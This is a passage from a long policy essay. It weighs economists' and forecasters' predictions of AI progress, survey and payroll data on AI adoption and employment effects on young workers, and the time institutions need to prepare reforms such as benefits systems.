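The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a person, whether or not employers use it. In the rapid scenario, an insurer could therefore still employ clerks whom AI could outperform.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. Superforecasters were a little more cautious, with 45 percent on slow and 13 percent on rapid, while the public put 18 percent on rapid. The middle economist's forecasts were:

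| Economists' median forecast | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid scenario | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labor force participation | 61.0% | about 59% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment | 5.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |

Labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6 percent in January 2025. Much of its expected fall comes from an aging population, but Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in the rapid-progress scenario to AI, or about 10 million jobs by 2050. In that scenario, AI experts expected economic growth of 5.3 percent a year by 2050, more than economists expected, but no group's median came near the 30 percent some researchers have discussed.

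Economists thus consider substantial AI progress more likely than not and still expect an economy close to its recent trend. The reason they gave most often was slow diffusion, since electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity measurably. They also mentioned trade wars, falling immigration, and shortages of power and chips. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about diffusion, and it does support the view that society has some time. But that support comes from what most of the economists agree on, not from their disagreement. Karger and colleagues suspect that respondents may have kept their forecasts too close to past trends because the survey displayed historical data prominently beside each question.

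The range around the medians is wide. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the survey, gives the economists' 80% interval for participation in 2050 in the rapid scenario as 45.5 to 61 percent. Each end of that interval is also the median of the economists' answers.

Karger and colleagues also pooled the economists' forecasts by fitting a probability curve to each economist's answers and averaging the curves. The result reflects both the disagreement among economists and each one's own uncertainty. The pooled curve, which assumes no particular scenario, gives a 10 percent chance that labor force participation will be below 56.9 percent at the start of 2030. That would leave roughly 15 million fewer people in the labor force than at the 2025 rate. A recession or early retirements could account for some of this, and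 the researchers warn that pooling may not be the most accurate way to combine forecasts. Even so, a state that began a six-year project to replace its benefits computers today would be about halfway through it at the start of 2030.

### Disagreement about effects

Tom Cunningham, one of the organizers of *We Must Act Now*, had argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree about the AI and not about the economics. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing up the variance in the forecasts, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread:

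**total variance = variance within scenarios + variance between scenarios**

If outcomes vary a great deal within a scenario, people are unsure what AI of a given ability would do. If the average outcome differs a great deal between scenarios, much depends on how fast AI improves. Each part then divides again, into the doubts that individual economists have and the differences between economists. For the economists, the shares were:

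| Source of variance | Growth, 2030 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual doubt about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| Individual doubt about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

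Most of the variance comes from the typical economist being very unsure of the answer, rather than from disagreement between economists. Nearly all of their disagreement about growth in 2030 (16.1 points out of 16.4) is about what happens within a scenario.

A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. If rapid progress adds only about one percentage point to growth, moving from 6.7 to 20 percent raises expected growth by only about 0.13 points. The economists' best guesses for growth in the rapid scenario are much further apart, with the middle half running from 2.9 to 4.5 percent.

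The result therefore depends on most of these economists believing that even rapid progress would change growth modestly. For someone who thought rapid progress would add ten points to growth, the same difference in odds would change expected growth by 1.3 points, and the pace of AI would matter a great deal. Cunningham could be wrong about these economists but right about the wider disagreement between them and people at AI companies. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not include the most extreme expectations of rapid progress.

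The scenarios also blur the distinction between disagreement about pace and disagreement about effects. Each one combines several abilities, so two economists imagining rapid progress may have different machines in mind, although their written explanations suggest that they mostly imagined similar ones. The researchers also had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios for this calculation, so some disagreement about pace counts as disagreement about effects. This probably matters little for growth in 2030, since the economists' medians for those two scenarios were only 0.6 points apart. A bigger problem is that the scenarios stop at 2030. Two economists who expect slow progress until then may disagree completely about the following twenty years, and the method would again count this as disagreement about effects. This may partly explain why the share for participation rises from 11.6 percent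 in 2030 to 39.7 percent in 2050.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys AI specialists, economists and superforecasters, gives the finding some independent support. In February 2026, its members gave the rapid scenario higher odds than Karger's respondents had, but their economic forecasts were almost the same. This suggests that people can change their minds about how fast AI is improving without changing their views about the economy.

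### Why this disagreement does not provide time

Two economists can agree that AI will outperform every clerk by 2030 but disagree about whether insurers will then lay off their clerks. They disagree about how much harm AI would do, and neither has said that the harm is far away. If the more pessimistic economist is right, society has little time to prepare, despite the other's doubts.

This kind of disagreement is also likely to last. A government can test AI systems every few months and learn a good deal about their abilities before most firms use them, but it can't test how many clerks will find other work. The evidence on that comes from insurers that have already adopted AI, so a government could see the rapid scenario happening and still not know how it would affect employment. Karger and colleagues found that economists' forecasts were most uncertain in that scenario.

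Disagreement about effects is a better reason to be cautious in choosing measures. Even on that choice, the economists were less divided than their forecasts might suggest. Sixty-two percent supported unemployment insurance that would pay workers displaced by automation 75 percent of their former salary for up to 18 months, although the median economist expected it to change neither growth nor participation. Only 14 percent supported a guaranteed job for anyone who wants one.

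### How late a five-year reform would be

People who forecast AI itself, rather than its economic effects, disagree about dates. An AI timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability or effect. In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord collects several timelines that give a full range of dates.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, forecast when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the forecast Ord reproduces, the most likely year is 2028, but Kokotajlo sees only a 27% chance that such AI will exist by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. So one of the most prominent believers in fast progress allows a 10% chance that such AI will take more than about 25 years to arrive. Ord's own forecast for transformative AI is also skewed towards later years but is wider, with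 a median of 2038 and a 1 in 5 chance within five years.

Definitions explain part of the gap between forecasts. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether such predictions can be graded, points out that the investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel defined it as AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90 percent of non-physical work for at most five times what a person costs, and its median forecast was 2050. Kokotajlo's definition requires at least as much ability but sets no limit on cost. His median is twenty years earlier, and the difference reflects disagreement about the pace of AI as well as about definitions.

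A range of dates makes it possible to calculate how likely a preparation is to be late. If it takes a fixed time, then

**chance of being late = chance that disruption comes within (delay before starting + lead time).**

If disruption comes at the same time as transformative AI, a five-year reform that begins now will be ready in 2031 and, on Ord's forecast, has about a 20 percent chance of being late. If the reform begins seven years from now, it will be ready in 2038, Ord's median, and has about a 50 percent chance of being late. The 30-point difference is the chance that disruption comes after 2031 but before 2038, when only the reform begun now would be ready. On Kokotajlo's forecast, even a reform that begins now is more likely than not to be late, because his median is earlier than 2031.

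Layoffs may not come at the same time as transformative AI. If slow adoption delayed them by two years, the reform that begins now would be late only if transformative AI arrived within three years. Ord gives that a 10 percent chance, which is half the risk without the delay. But layoffs could also come first. Ord defines transformative AI as able to take over the world or double the rate of scientific progress, and an insurer can replace its clerks with AI that is far less capable.

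### Mixing a fast forecast with a slow one

A government that cannot tell which experts are right can mix their forecasts, giving each a weight according to how credible it seems. Ord thinks one could do much worse than mix the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, who expected slower progress. The result shows what disagreement does to the expected wait. Here are two invented forecasters whom a government considers equally credible:

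| | Fast forecaster | Slow forecaster | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait until disruption | 6 years | 30 years | 18 years |
| Chance of disruption within 5 years | 50% | 4% | 27% |

Whether the disagreement is reassuring depends entirely on what a person believed before hearing it. Of two ministers who have heard the same two experts and now hold the same forecast, the one who had believed the fast forecaster expects to wait 12 years longer than before and can fairly call the disagreement good news, while the one who had believed the slow forecaster expects to wait 12 years less.

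This holds for any weights. If *w* is the weight on the fast forecaster, then

**expected wait = *w* × fast wait + (1 − *w*) × slow wait,**

which always lies between the two. Disagreement can never make the expected wait longer than the slowest forecaster already thinks it is. Someone who takes comfort in it is therefore relying on the slow forecast, and needs reasons to believe that forecast.

The mixture also changes what a government should do. In the earlier example, acting at once was cheaper than waiting if the chance of being caught unprepared was above about 5 percent for a cheap preparation and about 43 percent for an expensive one. If we use the table's five-year figures as that chance, the fast forecaster would pay for both preparations and the slow one for neither. A government that takes both forecasters seriously would make the cheap preparation now and put off the expensive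 one.

Averages can also mislead here. If disruption is equally likely to arrive in 2 years or in 100, the average wait is 51 years, but a reform that takes five years still has a 50 percent chance of being late.

### The record of AI forecasts

Forecasters' track records can help us decide how much weight to give their predictions. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The institute's later report, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*, compares their forecasts on 38 of the questions with what happened.

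Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and experts an 8.6 percent chance, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached it in July 2025. Across this and three other tests of AI, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent and experts 24.6 percent. Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Forecasters' accuracy on these short-term questions also had no clear relationship to their beliefs about long-term dangers, so the results don't show whose long-term forecasts to trust.

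Dates for general AI moved the same way. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049 when asked in 2021, in 2037 when asked in 2022 and in 2033 when asked in 2023, according to If Anyone Builds It's *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed*. The website If Anyone Builds It accompanies a book that warns of disaster from AI, but the change is large however it is interpreted. The expected wait fell from 28 years to 10 in two years. In 2021, a government relying on these forecasts could have planned four six-year projects in a row before general AI arrived, but by 2023 it could have planned only one.

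Other forecasts set dates that were too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions. Of the five it could settle by September, only the prediction that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal had come true. The other four missed their deadlines. They were that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90 percent of code, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year.

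Five prominent predictions are a poor sample, but their errors follow a pattern. Three of the four forecasts that expected change too soon were about AI doing people's jobs, while the forecasts in the 2022 tournament that proved too cautious were about AI's test scores. Participants in that tournament were also too optimistic about climate technology, expecting machines to be capturing at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air by 2024 as they actually were. Forecasters may tend to underestimate how fast AI's abilities grow and overestimate how fast people put a new technology to use. If so, the record supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption is slow, but not the view that the technology itself will stall.

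A missed forecast date is also only weak evidence that an event is far away. If AI agents were forecast to take over a kind of work in 2025 but do so in 2028, a state that postponed a six-year project because the forecast was wrong will still be unprepared.

The AI Futures Project has revised the dates in *AI 2027* in both directions. Around the beginning of 2026 it moved autonomous coding to the early 2030s and superintelligence to 2034, as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines automated coding as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. In a later update, the group judged that AI was advancing at roughly 70 to 90 percent of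 the pace in *AI 2027*. The newer forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so they are likely to be too early if anyone does.

An observer who saw only the January delay would have concluded that there was more time, or less if they saw only the April revision. Neither revision was large compared with the uncertainty Kokotajlo himself expresses.

### Whether disagreement shrinks as the event comes closer

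Waiting would be more attractive if forecasts became more certain each year. When a reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should narrow its range of dates for automated coding, it replied that the range should narrow on average but "could easily go up". If progress looks slower than expected, the likely dates move further into the future, where they are harder to estimate precisely.

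Disagreement between forecasters, unlike a single forecaster's uncertainty, need not shrink even on average, because two people can read the same evidence differently. Since 2023, Kokotajlo's forecast has moved later and Erdil's earlier, bringing them closer together, but they were still well apart on November 27, 2026. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, saw about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040.

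They mainly disagree about whether AI systems could use a fixed supply of computers and data so much more efficiently that ten years of progress would take about six months. Erdil does not think the evidence justifies much confidence that they could. This is a disagreement about the pace of AI, so Karger's finding about economists evidently does not describe everyone. The dispute may remain unsettled until somebody automates AI research. Both men still thought that even the lower figure was high enough to require a plan, and their host said they agreed on much more than he had expected.

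Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted that conversation, had just changed his own forecast. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. In Patel (2026), *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on November 13, he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030 and possibly within a year. One reason he changed his mind in about three months was mathematics, where AI had gone from struggling with high school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem. He argues that AI research resembles the problems AI already solves well, because researchers can try many ideas and measure which ones work. He also cites Anthropic's estimate that its Claude models led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work by August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

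Patel is one commentator and could change his mind again, but his case shows how quickly a long estimate can become a short one. If a state had postponed a six-year reform because of his earlier view, it could not have recovered the lost time when he changed it. Paul Christiano expects even less time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary that Christiano sees a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. Erdil gives a comparable event at most a 20 percent chance over about three years.

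The gap between experts' short and long timelines may have narrowed, but it now matters more. Ord, following the policy researcher Helen Toner, recalls that before ChatGPT a "short" timeline meant 10 to 20 years and a "long" one meant more than 30. Many people with long timelines now say 10 or 20 years, and those with short ones say less than five. When even the most worried experts spoke of 10 to 20 years, everyone could agree that there was time for a six-year reform. Now only the longer forecasts leave that much time, so experts disagree about whether the reform can be ready in time.

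An event can also be very close while prominent sources still dismiss it, leaving readers with no warning. *If Anyone Builds It* cites a 1903 New York Times article that predicted a working flying machine would take one to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew about two months later. This is a single example, chosen because it was so wrong, and plenty of confident denials have been correct.

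### A decade without an answer

In The Technium's *Our Uncertain Uncertainties*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly describes a future in which uncertainty about AI persists, although many people expect to know within about three years what AI will do to jobs and the economy. In his scenario, AI keeps advancing for 10 to 15 years, but each advance raises new questions before anyone has answered the old ones. By 2029, people still can't say whether general AI is possible or whether AI has disrupted employment, partly because they have had to change how they define and measure both. Kelly stresses that he is not predicting this future and hopes it does not happen.

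Ord lists signs that would suggest it was under way. Leading researchers would disagree about whether general AI had arrived, respected economists would be unable to tell whether productivity had gone up or down, and employment would jump in both directions without a clear trend. The first sign may already be visible. Ord mentions a February article in Nature arguing that today's best AI should count as general. He sets the bar higher but accepts that the question is debatable.

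In Kelly's scenario, uncertainty about AI lasts longer than most preparations for it would take. A state that waited 10 to 15 years for an answer and then spent six years rebuilding its benefits system would finish between 2042 and 2047, well after Ord's median date for transformative AI. Some of the harm might not be recognizable as harm at the time if economists were still arguing about how to count jobs.

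Kelly advises people to stop looking for a reliable prediction, imagine several futures and prefer decisions that leave more choices open later. Keeping choices open still allows for commitment, since he lists the postponement of marriages and careers among the symptoms of such a period, not among the remedies. A state following his advice would prefer a benefits system that can pay many kinds of claim to a program that trains people for one occupation. Kelly doubts that any single development would end the uncertainty, but he imagines a combination that would, which includes general AI unmistakably arriving within three years. If that happened, even a state that had started its six-year project today would still be three years short of a working system, and one that had waited for the answer would need all six.

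## How fast AI is reaching workplaces, and how early the data would warn

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, cite a software engineering test on which AI's score rose from 4.4 percent in 2023 to 71.7 percent in 2024. No survey shows AI use at work growing nearly that fast. A state deciding when to rebuild its benefits system needs to know how far use lags behind ability, and whether employment data would show in time that use was catching up.

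### Three surveys of AI at work

Every two weeks the U.S. Census Bureau surveys 200,000 businesses from a panel of 1.2 million, asking whether they have used AI in the last two weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). In the latest results, 25.0 percent of establishments had (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*), up from 3.7 percent in September 2023. Part of the increase comes from a change in the question. Until November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", and by then about 10 percent said yes. When it began asking about any business function, the figure jumped to about 18 percent (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). In October 2026, following an executive order, the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which may affect the answers again.

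*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports survey data showing that 18 percent of firms used AI last winter, counting every firm equally regardless of size. When firms are weighted by number of employees, the figure rises to 32 percent. Even that overstates the share of workers who use AI, since a firm counts as a user if a single department has tried it.

Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which draws on surveys of employees, reports that 44 percent of employees in technology use AI daily, compared with 8 to 17 percent in seven of the ten industries it tracks. Among employees whose organizations have adopted AI, 65 percent say it has made them more productive, but only 14 percent strongly agree that it has transformed how work gets done.

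The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people around the world about their companies in May and June for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Its figure for AI use is far higher than the Census Bureau's, largely because more than a third of respondents worked for organizations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue and most were senior managers or executives.

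| Who answered | What they reported | Latest | Earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. businesses | Used AI in the last two weeks | 25.0% | about 18% (late 2025) |
| U.S. employees | Use AI at work daily | 16% | 10% (August 2025) |
| U.S. employees | Use it at least a few times a week | 32% | 23% (August 2025) |
| U.S. employees | Use it at least a few times a year | 53% | 45% (August 2025) |
| Mostly managers, worldwide | Their organization regularly uses AI somewhere | 89% | 88% (2025) |
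| Mostly managers, worldwide | AI has added to operating profit | 37% | about 37% (2025) |

The earlier employee figures come from Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*, also published by Gallup. Daily use grew by 60 percent in a year, which is fast compared with the adoption of electricity. More companies were using AI throughout the business, but the share making money from it did not grow. Narayanan and Kapoor's theory of slow diffusion predicts roughly this pattern, in which people start using the tools well before their organizations change to fit them.

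### Where the gains get held up

Software helps show why heavy use of AI can change so little, because programmers adopted AI early and leave a record of each stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, then compared what the two did next.

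Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, produced about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180 percent more commits (saved batches of changes) and worked on 50 percent more projects, but released only 30 percent more software. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of new apps did not.

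The explanation Demirer and colleagues favor is that people still have to review the code and manage each release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more code is a poor replacement for more review. A simplified version of their model shows how tight the limit is. If code and review matter equally, then

**output = [(code⁻³ + review⁻³) ÷ 2]^(−1/3)**

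Suppose code and review both start at 1. If people review no faster than before, doubling the code raises output by 21 percent, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26 percent.

This limit slows AI's effects, but it can also hide how close they are. If developers write 2.8 times as much code and review stays the same, output in this example rises by 24 percent. If AI then speeds up review by the same factor, output rises to 2.8 times its original level. Similarly, an insurer could use AI to draft every claim decision while clerks check each one. Its staffing might barely change for years, then change quickly once it trusted AI to do the checking.

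Demirer and colleagues warn that software is the most advanced use of generative AI, so other industries may differ. Their data also exclude most software that companies build for themselves, where some of the extra code may have gone.

### The employment gap for young workers

Brynjolfsson, who helped organize *We Must Act Now*, and his coauthors looked for AI's effects on employment in payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for firms that together employ more than 26 million American workers. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that stayed in the records from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by large language models and divided them into five groups.

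The sample showed no widespread displacement. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6 percent across the sample and by about 4 percent even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. The widely quoted gap of 19 percent comes from comparing the two:

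**1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 19%**

Employment of young people in exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with their peers' employment. The actual decline is smaller, because almost half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people into exposed occupations, not because young workers there began leaving or losing their jobs at a higher rate than others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of how people use Anthropic's Claude to separate occupations where AI mostly does the task from those where it mostly assists. Employment of young people fell where AI mostly does the task, with no similar pattern where it mostly assists. This fits the idea that AI is replacing beginners, but the researchers call their results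 descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

### Is AI the cause?

The main rival explanation is remote work. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) examined 243 million new hires and 407 million online job ads. Taken separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When they put both into one model, the remote-work effect remained and the AI effect shrank sharply, often to a level they could not distinguish from zero.

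The effects of AI and remote work are hard to separate because the same office jobs tend to be exposed to both. Deming (2026), in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, puts the correlation between the two exposures at 0.77. Deming also notes that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. Remote work could plausibly reduce junior hiring because managers find it harder to train beginners they rarely meet. Liberty Street Economics' *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (2026), from the New York Fed, estimates that remote work can explain 64 percent of the recent rise in unemployment among young graduates.

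Brynjolfsson and colleagues get a different answer from the ADP data. Young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI did about 18 percentage points worse than in the least exposed fifth, or 15 points worse after adjusting for remote work. They also followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found that exposure to AI predicted less junior hiring. The disagreement between the two teams therefore seems to come from their data, and more elaborate statistics may not resolve it.

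Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation weakens the result more, halving the difference from 18 points to 9. Perhaps employers are less keen to hire graduates whose studies the pandemic disrupted. But AI is also particularly good at what people learn from textbooks, so this adjustment may remove part of AI's own effect.

Some of the decline also reverses an earlier boom. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss returned them to their pre-pandemic position around the time ChatGPT appeared. The reversal doesn't explain the other 17 points, and rising interest rates are a poor explanation for them, since adjusting for rates changes almost nothing.

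The ADP firms are larger than average, so they may not represent the country. For 2022 to 2024, the Census Bureau's American Community Survey shows a difference of about 2 points, compared with 13 in the ADP sample, and the survey's margin of error includes zero. Smaller firms outside the sample may have hired some of the young people missing from the ADP firms. But within professional, information and financial services, the two sources nearly agree, at 21 and 23 points. The difference therefore looks real at employers such as insurers, even if the ADP figure exaggerates it for the whole economy. How much of it AI caused is still unknown.

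### Call centers

If chatbots replace any workers early, it should be those who answer customers' questions. In October 2026, Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* put worldwide call center employment 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Employment had fallen year over year in each of the latest eight quarters, and in no other quarter since 2009. In middle-income countries, call center jobs grew in line with other office jobs until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or declined while the other jobs kept growing.

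That comparison makes a general slump an unlikely cause, but it doesn't rule out other changes specific to call centers. In the Philippines, however, contact centers and business process firms added roughly 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). AI may be helping to move such work there. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune that countries can trade labor more easily when AI makes language less of a barrier. This could be one reason the worldwide decline began in rich countries.

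A fall of 5.3 percent in two and a half years is slow for such an exposed industry, which supports the view that society has some time to prepare. But in the middle-income countries Revelio Labs studied, half of those who left for new work took other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Only 10.8 percent moved into the better-paid technical and customer roles that are still growing.

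### What uncertainty does to firms

Employers might also hire fewer beginners because they don't know what AI will be able to do. The economist Nicholas Bloom has studied such pauses. Waiting lets a firm learn more before it commits to hiring someone or building a factory, so when uncertainty suddenly rises, many firms put off both at once, and employment can fall before anything bad has happened.

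Suppose it costs an insurer 20 to hire and train a clerk. There is an even chance that AI will soon do the clerk's work, making the clerk worth nothing to the insurer. Otherwise the clerk is worth 60, so hiring now gains 10 on average. If the insurer waits a year to find out, a useful clerk is worth only 50, because a year of work is lost, but the insurer hires only if it still needs one. Waiting therefore has an even chance of gaining 30, after the 20 for hiring and training, which averages 15. The insurer leaves the post empty because waiting gains more, even though hiring now would be profitable on average and AI has not replaced anybody.

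Suppose the insurer and its rivals are instead considering an AI system, which also costs 20 and has an even chance of being worth 60 or nothing. If the rivals buy first and win over the insurer's customers, a year's delay might reduce the value of a working system to 30. Waiting would then give the insurer an even chance of gaining 10 or nothing, an average of 5. Buying at once gains an average of 10, so the insurer does better not to wait.

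| | Gain from acting now | Gain from waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hire a clerk | 10 | **15** |
| Buy an AI system while rivals may buy first | **10** | 5 |

So the same doubt about AI can stop an insurer from hiring and lead it to buy AI sooner. Uncertainty could bring forward both the use of AI and the harm to young workers, which is a problem for the claim that it gives society time. It is more likely to delay reorganizing a department around AI or dismissing experienced clerks than to delay trying a tool the firm can cancel.

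Adoption data show little sign that uncertainty is delaying AI. If uncertainty often made firms postpone AI, they would tend to fall short of their own plans. They did fall short in 2023. Businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25 percent in six months, but it grew by 14 percent, according to TechInformed's account of a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper. The Federal Reserve (2026) noted that adoption was in line with plans by the first half of 2025. Lichtenberg reports that the latest adoption rate is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier.

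This is a weak test, because firms that are too unsure about AI to plan for it can't be counted as missing a plan. Still, adoption has exceeded firms' forecasts, even if uncertainty is holding them back.

Companies are even less hesitant to spend on AI. Goldman Sachs estimates that companies worldwide will invest more than $1 trillion in it this year. Most of McKinsey's respondents expect their organizations to spend more on AI, even though the share reporting a profit from it is flat. Fear of being left behind could explain this, but so could confidence that the profits will come. Either way, companies can cut jobs to fund this spending before AI is able to do the work. Andy Challenger, whose firm tracks layoffs, said in April that money for jobs was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the workers.

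### Why employment data warn late

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes its main employment figures within days of the end of each month, but the first estimates are rough, which limits their value as an early warning. In early December the bureau lowered its figures for September and October by a combined 78,000 jobs. Goldman Sachs had estimated in June that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by a net 11,000 jobs a month. Two months of losses at that rate would total 22,000 jobs, less than a third of the correction.

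Changes in small groups also barely show up in national totals. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and about 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups of occupations in 2022. An 11 percent fall in employment among these exposed young workers therefore lowers total employment by at most about 0.6 percent over three and a half years, which ordinary job growth easily offsets.

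More detailed sources also have weaknesses. The Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the unemployment rate, includes too few young people in each occupation to show a clear trend. The American Community Survey is larger but slower, and in August 2026 Brynjolfsson and colleagues could use its data only up to 2024. Their payroll records cover many workers and are recent, and they promise monthly updates in their summary of the revised study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026). Those updates would provide data sooner but would not settle the dispute over what caused the employment gap.

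Some of the most closely watched figures, such as layoff counts and unemployment claims, can miss AI's effect on jobs because firms can stop hiring long before they dismiss anyone. Graduates who are never hired have no lost job on which to claim unemployment insurance. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs since May 2023 that companies blamed on AI, but its count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. Such counts can also swing widely within months, which can give a false impression that a crisis has started or ended. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 job cuts in May 2026 and for 1,265 in October, according to Challenger's firm.

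Asking firms about AI's effect does not solve the problem. When the Census Bureau asked last winter, 2.3 percent of firms said AI had increased their total employment, 2.0 percent said it had reduced it and 95.7 percent reported no change, as Tabarrok notes. These are shares of firms, so a large employer's cuts count no more than a small shop's new hire. An insurer that hired no trainees, but would have hired ten without AI, could also truthfully report no change.

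Firms' expectations give an earlier but less reliable signal. In McKinsey's survey, 39 percent of respondents expect AI to reduce their organization's workforce in the coming year, up from 32 percent a year ago. But only about half as many reported reductions over the past year as had expected them. A government that acted on these forecasts would have had a year's notice, but it would have prepared for about twice as many shrinking firms as there were.

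### How much time a late signal leaves

Suppose a state can't distinguish AI's effect from ordinary job turnover until AI is eliminating 1 percent of clerical jobs a year. Its benefits office can cope until the losses reach 8 percent a year. If the losses double every year, they get from 1 percent to 8 in three doublings:

**time left = (number of doublings × doubling time) − reporting delay**

If collecting and checking the data takes a year, the state has two years left when it receives the warning, but its new computer system takes six years.

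Better data would add little warning. If the state could detect losses of 0.5 percent, it would gain only one more year. To get six years' notice, it would have to detect losses of about 0.06 percent a year, or one clerical job in 1,600, and no survey could distinguish a loss that small from ordinary turnover.

The losses may not double, of course. Between July 2025 and June 2026 the gap for young workers widened from 15 to 19 percent, which is nowhere near doubling. If the losses instead rose by one percentage point a year, the state would have six years after the warning, just enough to finish its system. The trouble is that the two paths start out the same:

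| Years since AI's effect became detectable | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly losses if they double | 1% | 2% | 4% | **8%** | |
| Yearly losses if they rise steadily | 1% | 2% | 3% | 4% | **8%** |

The paths first differ in year two, but the data arrive a year late, so the state finds out in year three. If the losses have been doubling, they overwhelm the benefits office that same year.

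## How long institutions need, and which preparations can start now

Six years is a fairly ordinary time for a public institution to get a large system working. In 2007, Massachusetts hired a contractor to replace its unemployment insurance system. The new system began taking claims in July 2013, and faults then delayed some people's payments.

Laws about AI take about as long. The European Commission proposed the AI Act, which sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI, in April 2021. The act became law in August 2024, and its first bans applied in February 2025. Its rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of them to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, partly because the technical standards that companies needed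 were late. The original proposal also had no separate rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, which came out 19 months later, so lawmakers had to add some before passing the act.

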